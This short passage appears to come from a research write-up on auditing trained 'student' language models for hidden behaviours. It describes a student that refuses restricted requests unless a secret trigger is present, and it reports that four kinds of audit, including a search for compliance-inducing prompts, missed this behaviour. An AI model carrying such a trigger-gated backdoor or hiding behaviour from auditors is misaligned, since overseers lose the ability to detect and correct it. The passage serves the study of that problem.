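These audits did not use a hypothesis about the behaviour. An auditor who suspected it could have asked the student about false claims, which is how Madl measured the transfer. Another student had learned to refuse restricted requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. An auditor who suspected this but did not know the trigger could ask simple questions and still see only refusals. All four kinds of audit also missed this behaviour, including a search for prompts that would make the student comply without the trigger.
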